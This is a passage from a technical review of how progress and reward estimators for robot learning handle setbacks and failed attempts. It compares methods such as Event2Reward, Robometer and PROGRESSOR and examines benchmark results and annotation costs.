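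Nie and colleagues avoid having to decide how far the target should fall. Their loss for real stalls, which compares the scores during a stall with the score at a reference moment, is one of four in Event2Reward. Annotators mark the event and the reference moment, and the type of event determines the constraint:

| Event | Example | Zero loss if the score is |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | A fork stays on the table during repeated grasps | Within 0.02 of the reference |
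| Setback with recovery | A piece of fruit falls and the robot picks it up again | At least 0.1 below both the earlier and the recovered score |
| No further progress | The robot holds a cup outside a cabinet until the recording ends | No higher than the reference |
| Setback without recovery | A shoe slips from the gripper and stays outside the box | At least 0.1 below the reference |

For a setback with recovery, let $\bar{p}_a$ be the model's own score just before the loss of work and $\bar{p}_r$ its score once the robot has restored it. The loss for a moment $t$ in between is

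$$\ell(t) = \max\left(p_t - \min(\bar{p}_a, \bar{p}_r) + m,\ 0\right)^2 .$$

The margin $m$ is normally 0.1 and shrinks when the lower reference score is below 0.2. Suppose the model gives 0.62 before the fruit falls and 0.58 after the robot picks it up again. Any score up to 0.48 during the setback gives zero loss, while a score of 0.60 gives a loss of 0.0144. The margin is a convention, because it requires the same minimum fall for a slight slip as for a complete loss of work. But unlike ReSTEP's rule, it lets the network predict a larger fall when the images suggest one.

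Relations alone don't determine the scale of the scores. A model can satisfy many of them by giving almost the same score to every frame, because stalls and lack of further progress both allow equal scores. Nie and colleagues therefore also use timestep labels on successful recordings without events.

Annotators can label a relation without knowing how the attempt ended, because it concerns two moments in the same recording. This lets Nie and colleagues keep recordings whose outcome is unclear, though these are only 42 of the 72,592 they retained. The method matters far more for the 46,958 failures, which have known outcomes but no obvious progress values. The other retained recordings are 17,929 clean successes and 7,663 successes with at least one event. Nie and colleagues selected the recordings from a pool of 99,198, mostly from public collections of robot attempts.

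### Event2Reward's results

To isolate the effect of the relations, Nie and colleagues continued training copies of one partly trained model with different kinds of labels. They used each copy to reward policies learning four long simulated tasks. The second column shows the policies' average success rate over the course of training. The third shows how often, in 46 new recordings, the score was lower after an unrecovered setback than before it. The last shows the average difference between the highest and lowest score within a recording.

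| Labels | Policy success | Lower after setback | Score range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestep labels | 19.6% | 41.6% | 0.593 |
| Timestep labels and success–failure comparisons | 19.4% | 48.6% | 0.568 |
| Timestep labels and relations | 36.7% | 54.5% | 0.510 |
| Relations only | 8.3% | 58.9% | 0.002 |
| Timestep labels, with the relation loss off | 19.1% | 44.9% | 0.582 |

Adding relations nearly doubled the success rate. The last version sampled the same mixture of recordings without the relation loss, so the mixture doesn't explain the gain. The version trained only on relations ordered the most setbacks correctly, but its scores hardly varied, so the policies had almost no reward to learn from.

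Detecting setbacks remained difficult, however. Even with relations and timestep labels together, the score was lower after the setback in only 54.5% of comparisons, which is better than the 0% a clock would get but still unreliable. Somewhat surprisingly, an improvement of 10 to 13 percentage points here came with such a large gain in policy success. Nie and colleagues repeated the policy training five times but used one reward model per version, so chance variation between reward models could explain part of the difference.

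Policies trained on the complete system's rewards beat the best alternative in each of four sets of simulated tasks by 10 to 14 percentage points. After 30 minutes of training on real robots, they succeeded 60.0% of the time on three insertion tasks, compared with 37.8% for Robometer. On three other tasks, the rates were 90.0% and 81.7%. These systems also differ in their underlying models and pretraining, so the gains aren't due to the relations alone.

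The benefit of the large collection of labelled recordings is less clear. Nie and colleagues trained one version with it and one without, then adapted both to ten simulated tasks using a small set of recordings with relation labels. With 200 such recordings, the large collection raised average success during training by 3.4 percentage points (95% interval −2.5 to 9.2). With 40, the gain was 4.1 points (−0.6 to 8.9). A small number of labelled mistakes from the target task may therefore provide much of the benefit.

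### What the annotations cost

Cao and colleagues measured how long different kinds of annotation take, with 12 annotators and 100 recordings. Two reviewers then judged whether each annotation followed the instructions without needing revision.

| What annotators mark | Minutes per minute of video | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical progress scores | 2.6 | 76% |
| Stages and quality of execution | 1.5 | 90% |
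| Quality of execution only | 1.4 | 90% |
| Stage boundaries only | 1.1 | 96% |

Marking mistakes as well as stages adds about 0.4 minutes of work per minute of video, and still takes much less time than asking people for numerical progress scores. Wang and colleagues report no annotation times, but at 1.5 minutes of work per minute of video, labelling the 15.7 hours of ReSTEP would take about 24 hours, compared with 41 for numerical scores.

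For each real-robot task, Nie and colleagues needed about one minute to mark the events in five imperfect recordings, or about 12 seconds per recording. This isn't directly comparable with Grana's figures, which are per minute of video. For Nie and colleagues' large dataset, people inspected all of the nearly 100,000 raw recordings and annotated each one they kept. At 12 seconds each, a single pass over the kept recordings would take about 240 hours.

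A trained model can do part of this sorting. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervise twelve robots, which produce too much video to sort by hand. The model splits each rollout into segments where the robot makes progress, idles, causes a failure or recovers, and the researchers keep the useful segments to train the policy.

Automatic labels still need checking. Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose vision-language model, label the same recordings as their human annotators. The model and the annotators agreed on the main type of event in 87.6% of 8,146 recordings from RoboArena. Another person reviewed 1,370 recordings with conflicting or incomplete labels, and agreed with the human label in 1,079 cases and the model's in 230. Both labels were wrong in another 47. Using the model alone would have left errors in about one in seven recordings.

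## Failed attempts without progress labels

Annotating mistakes takes time, and a robot in training can produce hundreds of failed attempts a day. For most of these, researchers know only that the attempt failed. Several methods can train on them without anyone judging how far each one got.

### Why neither elapsed time nor zero works as a label

The timestep label $t/T$ is valid only if the task is complete at frame $T$. The last frame of a failed attempt may instead show a cup on the floor or an arm still hovering when the time limit ran out. Labeling failed attempts with $t/T$ would train the estimator to count elapsed time.

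The simplest alternative is to label every frame of a failed attempt zero. But most failed attempts start well, and their early frames look like those of successful attempts. With squared error, an estimator that can't tell the two apart learns the average label:

$$R^*(o) = p(o)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,t/T \mid o, \text{success}\,\right].$$

Here $p(o)$ is the share of training frames resembling $o$ that come from successful attempts. Suppose a beginner policy makes 100 attempts to put a cup on a shelf. It reaches the cup every time, lifts it 40 times and gets it onto the shelf 20 times. If each attempt contributes one frame per moment, the scores are:

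| Moment | Right progress | Share that go on to succeed | Score with zero labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper at the cup | 0.2 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Cup lifted | 0.4 | 50% | 0.20 |
| Cup on the shelf | 1.0 | 100% | 1.00 |

The score still rises in the right order, but the reward for reaching the cup shrinks to a fifth of what it should be, at a stage when that feedback would help the policy most. The score also depends on how often whoever collected the data succeeded. If 80 of the 100 attempts had succeeded, the same image of a gripper at the cup would get 0.16 instead of 0.04.

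A large network might also learn to tell failed attempts from successful ones before anything goes wrong. If people controlled the robot in the successes and a policy controlled it in the failures, the network could identify failures by the policy's jerky movement. It would then give a jerky robot a score near zero even when the robot was doing the task correctly.

### Comparing a failed attempt with a success

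A comparison loss avoids the problem by asking only which of two attempts does the task better. *Robometer* combines it with two other losses:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + L_{\text{prog}} + L_{\text{succ}} .$$

The comparison loss is $L_{\text{pref}}$. The model watches two clips and outputs a probability $P$ that the first does the task better. If $y$ is the number of the clip that is actually better, the loss is

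$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\big[\mathbb{1}_{y=1}\log P + \mathbb{1}_{y=2}\log(1-P)\big].$$

If the model gives the better clip a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At 0.5, it is 0.69.

The progress loss, $L_{\text{prog}}$, applies only to the first clip. Its target is the timestep label, which Robometer spreads over ten bins between 0 and 1. For example, if two neighbouring bins are centred at 0.35 and 0.45, a label of 0.42 becomes a weight of 0.3 on the lower bin and 0.7 on the upper one. The model learns to predict these weights, and its progress score is the weighted average of the bin centres.

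The success loss, $L_{\text{succ}}$, trains a separate output to predict the probability that the task is complete at each frame. It skips frames just before completion, where people might disagree about whether the task is done.

To build a pair from a success and a failure, Robometer takes two attempts with the same instruction and marks the successful one as better. If the failed attempt comes first, the model gets no progress loss for that pair. Some attempts in RoboArena, the collection of human-scored policy tests, come with a score for partial success, so Robometer can also compare two unsuccessful attempts and prefer the one with the higher score. (The paper's appendices disagree about whether it also uses these scores as progress labels for the final frame.)

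The order of the two clips is enough for training, because the success ranks higher whether the failed attempt got 10% or 90% of the way. The good early steps of a failed attempt are also fairly safe from being scored too low. If one clip shows only the flawless opening of a failed attempt and the other shows the same stage of a success, the model can't distinguish them. Its best prediction is then a 0.5 probability that either clip is better, which doesn't push the progress score towards zero.

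For the same reason, comparing a failed attempt with an expert's can't teach the model to distinguish a near-success from a hopeless attempt, since both lose. The comparison also doesn't show when the attempt went wrong, because the model can sometimes pick the better clip from the last frame alone.

### How comparisons affect the progress score

Robometer's comparison loss can affect its progress score only indirectly. A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters produces progress scores and comparisons through separate outputs. The progress output for each frame can use only the first clip up to that frame, while the comparison output can use both clips in full. Training on comparisons improves the progress score only if the network learns visual features that both outputs use. For example, the network may have to detect whether the gripper is holding anything to tell a success from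 a failure, and the progress output can then use that information too.

The more common approach, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each trajectory its own score $S$ without reference to the other and sets

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_1-S_2)}} .$$

*Robometer* found that joint comparison worked better than Bradley–Terry, although Bradley–Terry might be expected to do better because it has to place all the attempts on a common scale. On the paper's set of recordings from unfamiliar scenes, the rollout ranking score (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.643 with the joint comparison and 0.325 with Bradley–Terry, and the success–failure gap was 0.320 with the joint comparison and 0.242 with Bradley–Terry. The paper attributes the difference to the network's ability to compare two clips directly when it watches both, while separate scores depend more on calibration across training batches.

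The comparison output is more accurate at identifying wrong tasks than poor attempts. On pairs from the same recordings, it was correct 97.6% of the time when the two clips showed different tasks and 82.5% when they differed in quality.

### Where the outcome labels come from

Comparing attempts still requires judging which ones succeeded. SOAR, one of the datasets in Robometer's training collection, contains attempts that a policy made without supervision, and a vision-language model supplied both the instructions and the success labels. Many of these labels were wrong, and some instructions were impossible to carry out in the scene. A second model checked the recordings, and the researchers removed 45% of them. They also dropped any failure whose instruction matched no successful attempt, because there was no success to compare it with.

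Some successful recordings are useful for comparisons even though their timestep labels are poor. When operators stop filming at very different times after finishing the task, $t/T$ is unreliable as a progress label, but the recording still shows a success. Robometer uses several such datasets only for comparisons, including one with 108,118 trajectories.

Real failures are a small part of the collection. The datasets that mix good and bad attempts contain about 140,000 trajectories, or 13% of the total, and nearly three quarters of these come from simulators. That leaves about 38,000 real trajectories, some of which are successes.

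### How much comparisons and failures each contribute

To separate the two effects, the researchers trained three versions of Robometer on simulated LIBERO tasks. The first learned only to predict progress on 1,709 successful demonstrations. The second added comparisons built from the same demonstrations. The third added 1,929 failed trajectories. They tested all three on successful and failed attempts at the unseen LIBERO-90 tasks.

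They also trained versions on the full collection of about one million trajectories and tested them on the recordings from unfamiliar scenes. The first two were trained without failed attempts. "Ranking" again means Kendall's $\tau$, and "gap" means the success–failure gap.

| Training | Ranking, LIBERO-90 | Gap, LIBERO-90 | Ranking, new recordings | Gap, new recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
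| With comparisons | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failures | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The correlation between score and time on successful videos was between 0.90 and 0.98 in every case, so it would have shown almost none of this improvement.

On LIBERO-90, adding failures raised the ranking score by 0.18, while adding comparisons raised it by 0.11. On the new recordings, comparisons built without any failures raised the score more, by 0.23, while adding failures raised it by 0.10. Both steps improved the ranking in all six groups of new recordings, each made with a different robot setup, so the improvements are probably not due to chance. Their size is less certain because the paper reports only one figure per version.

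The new recordings are a better test of real failures than the LIBERO set. The LIBERO failures were apparently all made by replaying demonstrations with random noise added to every action, in both the training and test sets. Training an estimator on some noisy replays should help it recognize others, even if it helps less with a policy that repeatedly grasps in the wrong place.

Adding the failures also more than doubled the LIBERO training data, from 1,709 to 3,638 trajectories, so some of the gain may come from greater visual variety. The earlier ablation of pair types is consistent with this. The version trained without pairs of better and worse attempts still had a LIBERO-90 ranking score of 0.89, while the version trained without any failed trajectories scored 0.74. The two should score about the same if failures help only as the worse attempt in those pairs. They differ probably because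 the first version was still trained on the failed videos in other pairs, for example as the video that doesn't match the instruction.

The gain from comparisons without failures is also hard to attribute. These comparisons use rewound clips and mismatched instructions, which can also be given progress labels that fall or stay at zero. It is unclear whether the progress-only version trained on these examples. If it didn't, part of the improvement from 0.31 to 0.54 may come from these labels rather than from comparing clips. Rewound clips could account for much of the gain, since removing them hurt the full model more than removing any other kind of pair.

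Training on failures and comparisons was not enough without a pretrained vision-language model. *Robometer* also trained an enlarged, 500-million-parameter version of ReWiND's network on the same progress labels, comparisons and failures. Its ranking score was −0.14 on LIBERO-90 and 0.01 on the new recordings. It also did poorly on successful videos, where its predictions had a correlation of about 0.5 with time, so it seems to have learned little about progress in general.

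Training on failures from the setting where the estimator will be used can help considerably. The researchers fine-tuned Robometer on RoboFAC, a dataset of about 11,000 simulated and real trajectories that include failures and corrections. Its ranking score on that dataset rose from 0.436 to 0.802, and the success–failure gap rose from 0.141 to 0.302. The underlying vision-language model, fine-tuned the same way but without Robometer's earlier training, reached only 0.102 on ranking, although it did learn to follow the order of frames, with a correlation with time of 0.727. The earlier training evidently provided most of what the model needed to learn from the new failures.

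### Learning from outcomes alone

Another option is to predict whether the attempt will succeed or fail instead of estimating progress. Researchers have trained on both outcomes for some time. For example, Zhang and colleagues' survey describes Video-Language Critic, which learns a reward from successful and failed clips and gets its failures from noisy or random policies.

A related method is to learn the time remaining until success. *Robometer* places the value function of $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a 2025 system from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, in this family. A value function predicts how well things will go from the current state. Failed attempts can train a value function without progress labels, as a simple version shows.

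In a successful attempt, label each frame with the number of seconds left until success. In a failed one, give every frame the same large distance $C$. With squared error, the estimator learns the average of these labels:

$$D(o) = p(o)\,d(o) + \big(1-p(o)\big)\,C .$$

Here $p(o)$ is the chance of success from a state like $o$, and $d(o)$ is the average time left when the attempt does succeed. With $C$ set to 30 seconds, the cup task might look like this:

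| Moment | Chance of success | Seconds left if successful | Distance to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper at the cup | 60% | 8 | 16.8 |
| Cup lifted | 80% | 6 | 10.8 |
| Cup dropped but upright | 50% | 9 | 19.5 |
| Cup broken | 0% | – | 30.0 |

The distance rises by 8.7 seconds when the dropped cup lands upright and by 19.2 seconds when it breaks, because attempts that reach these states turn out differently. Nobody marked the drop or decided how much progress it undid. Rules based on annotation struggle to distinguish an upright cup from a broken one, as the previous section showed.

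The training data needs to include failures. If it contains only expert demonstrations, $p(o)$ is 1 everywhere and $D(o)$ is just the time remaining, which amounts to a timestep label counted backwards and has the same weaknesses.

The method is also closely related to labelling failures zero. Converting the distance to a score between 0 and 1 gives

$$1 - \frac{D(o)}{C} = p(o)\left(1-\frac{d(o)}{C}\right),$$

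which is what an estimator would learn if failed frames had a label of zero and successful frames had a label of $1-d/C$. So zero labels are defensible after all, provided the output is treated as a prediction of success for a particular policy and not as a measure of work done.

If a policy often drops cups, its value function will assign a low value to a firmly held cup, even though the robot has done everything right so far. As the policy improves, the old values become too low and someone has to retrain the value function on new attempts. This is acceptable for improving one robot on one task, but a measure that doesn't depend on the policy is preferable for an estimator meant to score many different policies.

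Outcome training also needs many attempts that pass through similar states. If the true chance of success is 80%, an estimate from 20 attempts has a standard error of about nine percentage points, nearly half the change the table shows between reaching the cup and lifting it. With few attempts, the estimator will lower its estimate after harmless movements that happened to precede a failure. A large network can also memorize the training videos and predict the outcome from an irrelevant detail in the first frame, such as the position of a chair. Comparisons between successes and failures have this weakness too.

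### Lowering scores on the policy's own attempts

A third approach doesn't require outcome labels. *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues) treats all of the learning policy's behavior as probably worse than the expert's, and lowers the estimator's scores for it during training.

Their estimator takes three images: the start, the current state and the goal. It outputs a normal distribution over progress, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. On expert video, the target mean is the current frame's relative position between the start and goal frames, so it is a timestep label for a section of the video. The reward for the policy is

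$$r = \mu - 0.4\,H,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the distribution, which increases with its spread. An uncertain estimate therefore earns less reward than a confident one with the same mean.

While the policy trains, the researchers update the estimator repeatedly, using two kinds of data:

1. On expert frames, they train it on the usual timestep labels.
2. On frames from the policy's recent attempts, they take the current estimate $\mu$ and train the estimator towards $0.9\mu$. They call this "push-back".

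This helps when, for example, the estimator has learned to rely on the arm's position and gives a score of 0.9 to an arm next to the shelf with an empty gripper. The policy learns to go there repeatedly. Each time, the estimator trains towards 0.9 times its current score, so if it reaches each target in turn, the targets are 0.81, 0.73 and then 0.66. No expert frame shows an empty gripper next to the shelf, so the expert data doesn't raise the score again, and the false reward gradually disappears.

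If the policy behaves like the expert, the two kinds of training pull in opposite directions. Let $w$ be the weight of the policy's frames among all training frames that look alike, and let $p$ be the expert label. If both losses act like squared errors, the score settles at

$$\mu = \frac{(1-w)\,p}{(1-w)+0.1\,w} .$$

With equal weights, the score for real progress falls by only 9%, to $0.91p$. Labelling the policy's frames zero would give $0.5p$. But if 90% of the weight is on the policy's frames, push-back lowers the score to $0.53p$. If the network can distinguish the policy's frames from the expert's at all, for example by a slightly different grip, $w$ is effectively 1 for those frames and the score drifts towards zero, however good the attempt is.

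The danger is therefore greatest when the policy succeeds by an alternative method, because push-back can't distinguish that from a mistake without labels for which attempts succeeded. Push-back also continues after the policy has learned the task.

Ayalew and colleagues trained policies on six Meta-World tasks, with 100 expert demonstrations per task and five runs per method. Push-back clearly improved learning, especially for opening a door and using a hammer. On the simplest task, moving the arm to a target, the policy reached a high success rate after a tenth of the training and then got worse. The decline was smaller without push-back. The researchers suspect that the estimator had begun to penalize behaviour close to the expert's, which the formula predicts if the policy's frames come to dominate near the target. They suggest that varying the factor of 0.9 during training might help.

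It isn't clear how sensitive the method is to this factor. An appendix to the preprint of *PROGRESSOR* (2024) compares several values, but only on the hammer task and with one random seed. It also describes a factor of 0 as no push-back, but in the formula 0 would give the strongest push-back and 1 would give none. The real-robot tests don't show the factor's effect either, because they used a frozen estimator that never trained on the robot's own attempts.

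*ProgAgent* (2026) takes a similar approach, but pushes its estimates for the policy's attempts towards a distribution with a mean of zero and a high variance. This is closer to labelling the attempts as zero progress than PROGRESSOR's gradual reduction is, because the target doesn't depend on the current estimate. However, the high variance trains the estimator to be unsure about unfamiliar frames instead of confident that no progress has occurred.

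### Failed attempts by screen-based agents

Agents that operate phones and computers through the screen also produce many failed attempts without progress labels. Here, developers can ask a language model to judge each action from the screenshots. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that rates every action +1 if it was necessary, 0 if it was harmless but useless, and −1 if it pushed the task off course. These ratings let a failed attempt keep credit for its good steps. The judge also gives the whole attempt a score,

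$$R = 0.5\,\frac{N_{\text{done}}}{N_{\text{nec}}} + 0.5\,\frac{N_{\text{nec}}}{T},$$

where $N_{\text{nec}}$ is the number of necessary subgoals, $N_{\text{done}}$ is the number reached and $T$ is the number of steps taken. An agent that reaches three of four subgoals in eight steps gets 0.625. Taken literally, though, an agent that gives up after one step without reaching any subgoal would get 2.0, so the second term presumably has a cap.

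*Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) ranks failed attempts against each other, which isn't possible when each failure is only paired with a success. It compares screenshots to find where a failed attempt departs from a successful one, then estimates how many wrong steps followed. In one example, two attempts go wrong at the same point, and the method ranks the one that continues with useless actions as a more serious failure than the one that stops immediately. Comparing images works better for screens than for camera images because an app usually looks the same each time it opens. However, the ranking trains the agent's policy directly, not a progress estimator. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) keeps the outcome label binary but adds a written diagnosis of why the attempt succeeded or failed. It also prompts a model to judge, before each action, whether that action is possible on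 the current screen and likely to advance the task.

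## How well the estimators score real failures

Many tests in earlier sections favoured the model being tested because the failures came from the same source as its training data. Several studies avoid this by running different models on the same real attempts. The better models order most attempts correctly on simple tasks, but they do much worse on complex tasks and often fail to detect when a robot undoes its work.

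### Agreement with human judges

Tian and colleagues took their test attempts from RoboArena. An evaluator there gives a robot an instruction, and several policies attempt it from similar starting positions. The evaluator scores each attempt from 0 to 100 without knowing which policy produced it. The comparison covered 723 tasks, with two to six attempts at each.

Three models scored the attempts:

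- ReWiND, which Tian and colleagues trained on successful demonstrations from Open-X.
- GVL, Ma and colleagues' method of scoring shuffled frames, here with GPT-5.
- Robo-Dopamine, a fine-tuned vision-language model that compares two moments and predicts how far the robot moved towards or away from the goal. It also gets a picture of the finished task.

Tian and colleagues took each pair of attempts with different human scores and checked whether the model gave the better attempt a higher total. Random guessing would be right half the time.

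| Type of task | Number of tasks | Accuracy of the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 427 | 72–77% |
| Reorienting an object | 68 | Low to mid 60s |
| Pouring | 30 | Low to mid 60s |
| Tool use, such as erasing a whiteboard | 47 | 52–62% |

Pick-and-place failures tend to be obvious, as when the robot grabs the wrong object. On tool use, the weakest model did little better than guessing. The tool-use figures are uncertain because the category is small. If its 47 tasks supplied 200 pairs, for example, the standard error would be about 3.5 percentage points.

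Summing the progress scores may also have lowered the accuracies, because a sum favours long attempts. Suppose a model outputs the correct progress once per second. A robot that advances steadily and finishes in ten seconds gets a total of 5.5. A robot that gets 60% of the way in six seconds and then stands still until a 20-second limit gets 10.5. The failure would then rank above the success even though every score was correct. Comparing the final scores, 1.0 and 0.6, would avoid this.

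Individual recordings show more directly that the models score failures too high. In one, the robot has to pour nuts from a red cup onto a plate. Some of the nuts land outside the plate, but the scores from ReWiND and GVL keep rising. In another, from Tian and colleagues' own lab, the robot has to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but all three models still give high scores.

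Training on reversed pouring could cause the error with the nuts, but GVL made the same error without such training, so this case isn't evidence that rewinding caused it.

It is also unclear exactly how Tian and colleagues trained ReWiND. The loss they print is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t - \frac{t}{T}\right)^2 + \left(r_t^-\right)^2,$$

where $r_t$ is the score on a demonstration and $r_t^-$ the score on a synthetic negative. The second term pushes the score towards zero at every frame of the negative. ReWiND treats mismatched videos this way, but it gives rewound clips falling labels, and the printed loss has no term for those. Applied to rewound clips, it would give their forward part a target of zero, while the same frames in the original demonstration have a target of $t/T$.

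Tian and colleagues write that they followed ReWiND's published code, so their model probably trained with falling labels, and the formula is probably a simplification. Their appendix doesn't settle this. Either way, they tested only one version of ReWiND, so the study can't show how much rewinding helped or hurt.

### Ranking attempts by unfamiliar robots

*Robometer* compares a wider set of models on its own recordings from unfamiliar scenes, which none of the models had trained on. The table shows the correlation between score and time on successful videos, and the rollout ranking (Kendall's $\tau$) based on each attempt's final score. VLAC is a robot policy that also predicts the change in progress between two images.

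| Model | Correlation with time | Rollout ranking |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND, retrained on Robometer's data | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| VLAC | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| GVL, using GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
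| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |

If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.64 means that the model orders 82% of pairs correctly, and a $\tau$ of 0.50 means 75%. Two of the other models were at a disadvantage. Robo-Dopamine ran without the goal picture it was built to use. RoboReward has only five possible scores, so it often gives two attempts the same score. These ties add nothing to $\tau$, even when the model orders the remaining pairs well.

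The smaller RoboReward model and Robometer start from the same vision-language model, so their results are easier to compare. With the same training data, Robometer's method raised the ranking score from 0.50 to 0.55. Training on the full collection of a million trajectories raised it to 0.64. The larger collection contains more real failures, but also more robots, tasks and camera angles, so the comparison doesn't show which of these helped.

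The averages give equal weight to six groups of 24 to 304 recordings each. These sizes come from a table that lists 571 recordings, although the main text gives the total as 976. Weighting the groups by size lowers Robometer's score to about 0.58 and the smaller RoboReward model's to about 0.46, so Robometer's lead doesn't depend on the small groups.

ReWiND scored 0.01, which is no better than guessing, even though it trained on the million trajectories and the rewound clips. Rewinding doesn't explain the low score, because Robometer uses it too and does worse without it. The enlarged ReWiND network from the previous section, which trained with Robometer's comparisons and failures, also scored 0.01. The two versions have the same correlation with time, so they may be the same model listed twice in the paper.

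Either way, the likely cause is that ReWiND lacks Robometer's pretrained vision-language model. ReWiND uses fixed features from separate image and text models, and its transformer has to learn how these features relate to a task from robot data alone.

This result is hard to reconcile with the RoboArena study, where ReWiND ordered at least 72% of pick-and-place pairs correctly. Familiarity with the robot may not explain the difference. ReWiND had probably trained on demonstrations that looked similar to RoboArena's recordings, because RoboArena uses the same robot setup as DROID, which is part of Open-X. But one group of the new recordings also shows a DROID-style robot, and ReWiND's ranking score there was only 0.08. The two studies also used different training data, implementations of ReWiND and ways of scoring a whole attempt, any of which could have contributed to the difference.

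### Raising an alarm when an attempt fails

Progress scores can also be used to detect failures while the robot is running. *Robometer* tested this on 100 attempts at seven tasks, of which 70 failed. The rule computes the correlation between score and time over a sliding window, usually of five scores, and flags a failure if the correlation drops below −0.5. An attempt counts as a success if that never happens, or if Robometer's separate success output predicts that the task is complete.

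The next table compares Robometer with three other models and with a method that measures the uncertainty in a robot policy's output. The third column averages the first two.

| Method | Failures caught | Successes recognized | Average | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy uncertainty | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 0.48 |
| VLAC | 95% | 10% | 52.5% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20% | 100% | 60.0% | 0.33 |
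| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 69% | 63% | 66.0% | 0.74 |
| Robometer | 77% | 70% | 73.5% | 0.81 |

Two of the table's five F1 scores are misleading. For failure detection, F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The uncertainty method catches no failures, so its F1 should be 0, but the table lists 0.48. That score and VLAC's make sense only as measures of how well the methods identify successes. The other three scores fit the usual definition.

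F1 also rewards flagging every attempt when most attempts fail. With 70 failures in 100 attempts, doing so would give an F1 of 0.82, slightly better than Robometer's 0.81. The average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left unflagged is a fairer measure, because flagging everything scores only 50%. Robometer still leads on this average, but it catches roughly six more failures than RoboReward and raises roughly two fewer false alarms, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

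Performance also varied by task. On the towel-folding task, Robometer correctly identified 54% of the failures and 56% of the successes, which is close to guessing. On the banana task, the figures were 100% and 75%.

The alarm rule can catch a long stall because of noise in the scores. It requires a clearly negative correlation between score and time, so a perfectly flat score would not trigger it. In practice scores fluctuate a little, and correlation ignores the size of the fluctuations. Five random scores have a correlation with time below −0.5 about 20% of the time, so over ten separate windows there is an 89% chance of at least one alarm. The same noise could set off a false alarm when a robot pauses to line up its gripper.

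### Benchmarks for setbacks and missing views

A newer benchmark tests separately how well models rank finished attempts and how well they detect setbacks. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,117 videos of policies controlling five types of real robot. Annotators labelled which of the task's conditions were met at each moment and whether the camera view was good enough to judge the task.

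Ordinary recordings contain few cases in which a robot appears to make progress without doing so. Liang and colleagues therefore built four sets of paired examples from real attempts. The cup task from the first section can illustrate them:

| What the set tests | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The gripper closes and rises, but the cup stays on the table | Score it below a successful lift |
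| A broken requirement | The robot puts the cup in the sink instead of on the shelf | Score it below a correct placement |
| A condition that is met and then lost | The cup reaches the shelf and falls off | Lower the score after the fall |
| A missing view | The arm hides the cup from the only camera | Signal that the view is insufficient |

These tests require only a ranking or an abstention, so nobody has to assign a progress value to a fallen cup. They can also compare models with different outputs, such as a success probability and a percentage of progress.

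The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to select good ones or filter out bad ones. Scores during an attempt tracked elapsed recording time more closely than the state of the task. RoboReward, for example, was good at filtering finished attempts but the worst at detecting setbacks. No model's output indicated when the view needed to judge the attempt was missing.

RoboReward's weakness makes sense, because nothing in its training requires the score to fall during an attempt. But training on labels that fall is evidently not enough, since Robometer was trained on them and still rarely lowered its score after the fumbles that Qin and colleagues recorded.

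The RoboValue benchmark also tests timing. Liu and colleagues take recordings with exactly one error and check whether the model's score drops most when the error starts. This matters for keeping the good part of a failed attempt as training data. If the drop comes five seconds late, five seconds of bad behaviour end up among the good examples.

They also compare three continuations of the same mistake: the error continues, a recovery succeeds, or a recovery fails. They stop measuring the failed recovery before the next part of the task begins, so that later progress can't hide the unresolved error. A model that gives credit for any corrective movement will do well while the robot tries to recover, but will then fail to distinguish a successful recovery from a failed one.

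Such benchmarks depend on trustworthy labels. Tian and colleagues criticize evaluations that take their labels from simple rules or other models, because an estimator can match those labels and still disagree with people. Some newer data share this limitation. Nie and colleagues show examples of unrecovered setbacks in simulated LIBERO tasks, such as a coffee pot that falls behind a stove, but these annotations are machine-made and no person verified them.

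### Adding failures to a prompt

Tian and colleagues blame the models' optimism on a shortage of real failures in their training data. To test this cheaply, they put examples of failure into GVL's prompt. They compared three kinds of example, each adding to the one before:

1. **Descriptions.** A language model condensed the RoboArena evaluators' comments on a task into a short list of typical failures, such as grasping the right object but not releasing it.
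2. **Images.** The prompt also included frames from real attempts that had failed in these ways.
3. **Progress scores.** The prompt also gave a score for each frame of a failed attempt.

RoboArena has only one human score per attempt, so the researchers used GPT-5 to get frame-by-frame scores. They had it score a pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores whose totals put the pair in the same order as the human evaluator did. They used the scores for the worse attempt as the example.

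Descriptions alone made little difference. Adding images improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing. Images were not enough on the hardest tasks, but adding progress scores improved accuracy by about 10% on pouring and tool use. In one recording of a robot dropping a wiper, GVL's score fell sharply at the drop only when the prompt included example scores.

This suggests that GPT-5 had trouble connecting a written description of a failure with what the failure looks like on camera. Tian and colleagues didn't retrain any model, so the result doesn't show that training on real failures would have the same effect. They also didn't try reversed or simulated clips in the prompt, so we can't tell whether real failures are better than synthetic ones. Scored examples of success might also have helped, by showing the model how to use the scale.

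The gains may also be too high, because the failure examples came from the same tasks as the test attempts, and possibly from the same recordings. When Tian and colleagues took a goal picture for Robo-Dopamine from a successful attempt, they removed that attempt from the test, but they don't mention doing the same for the failure examples.

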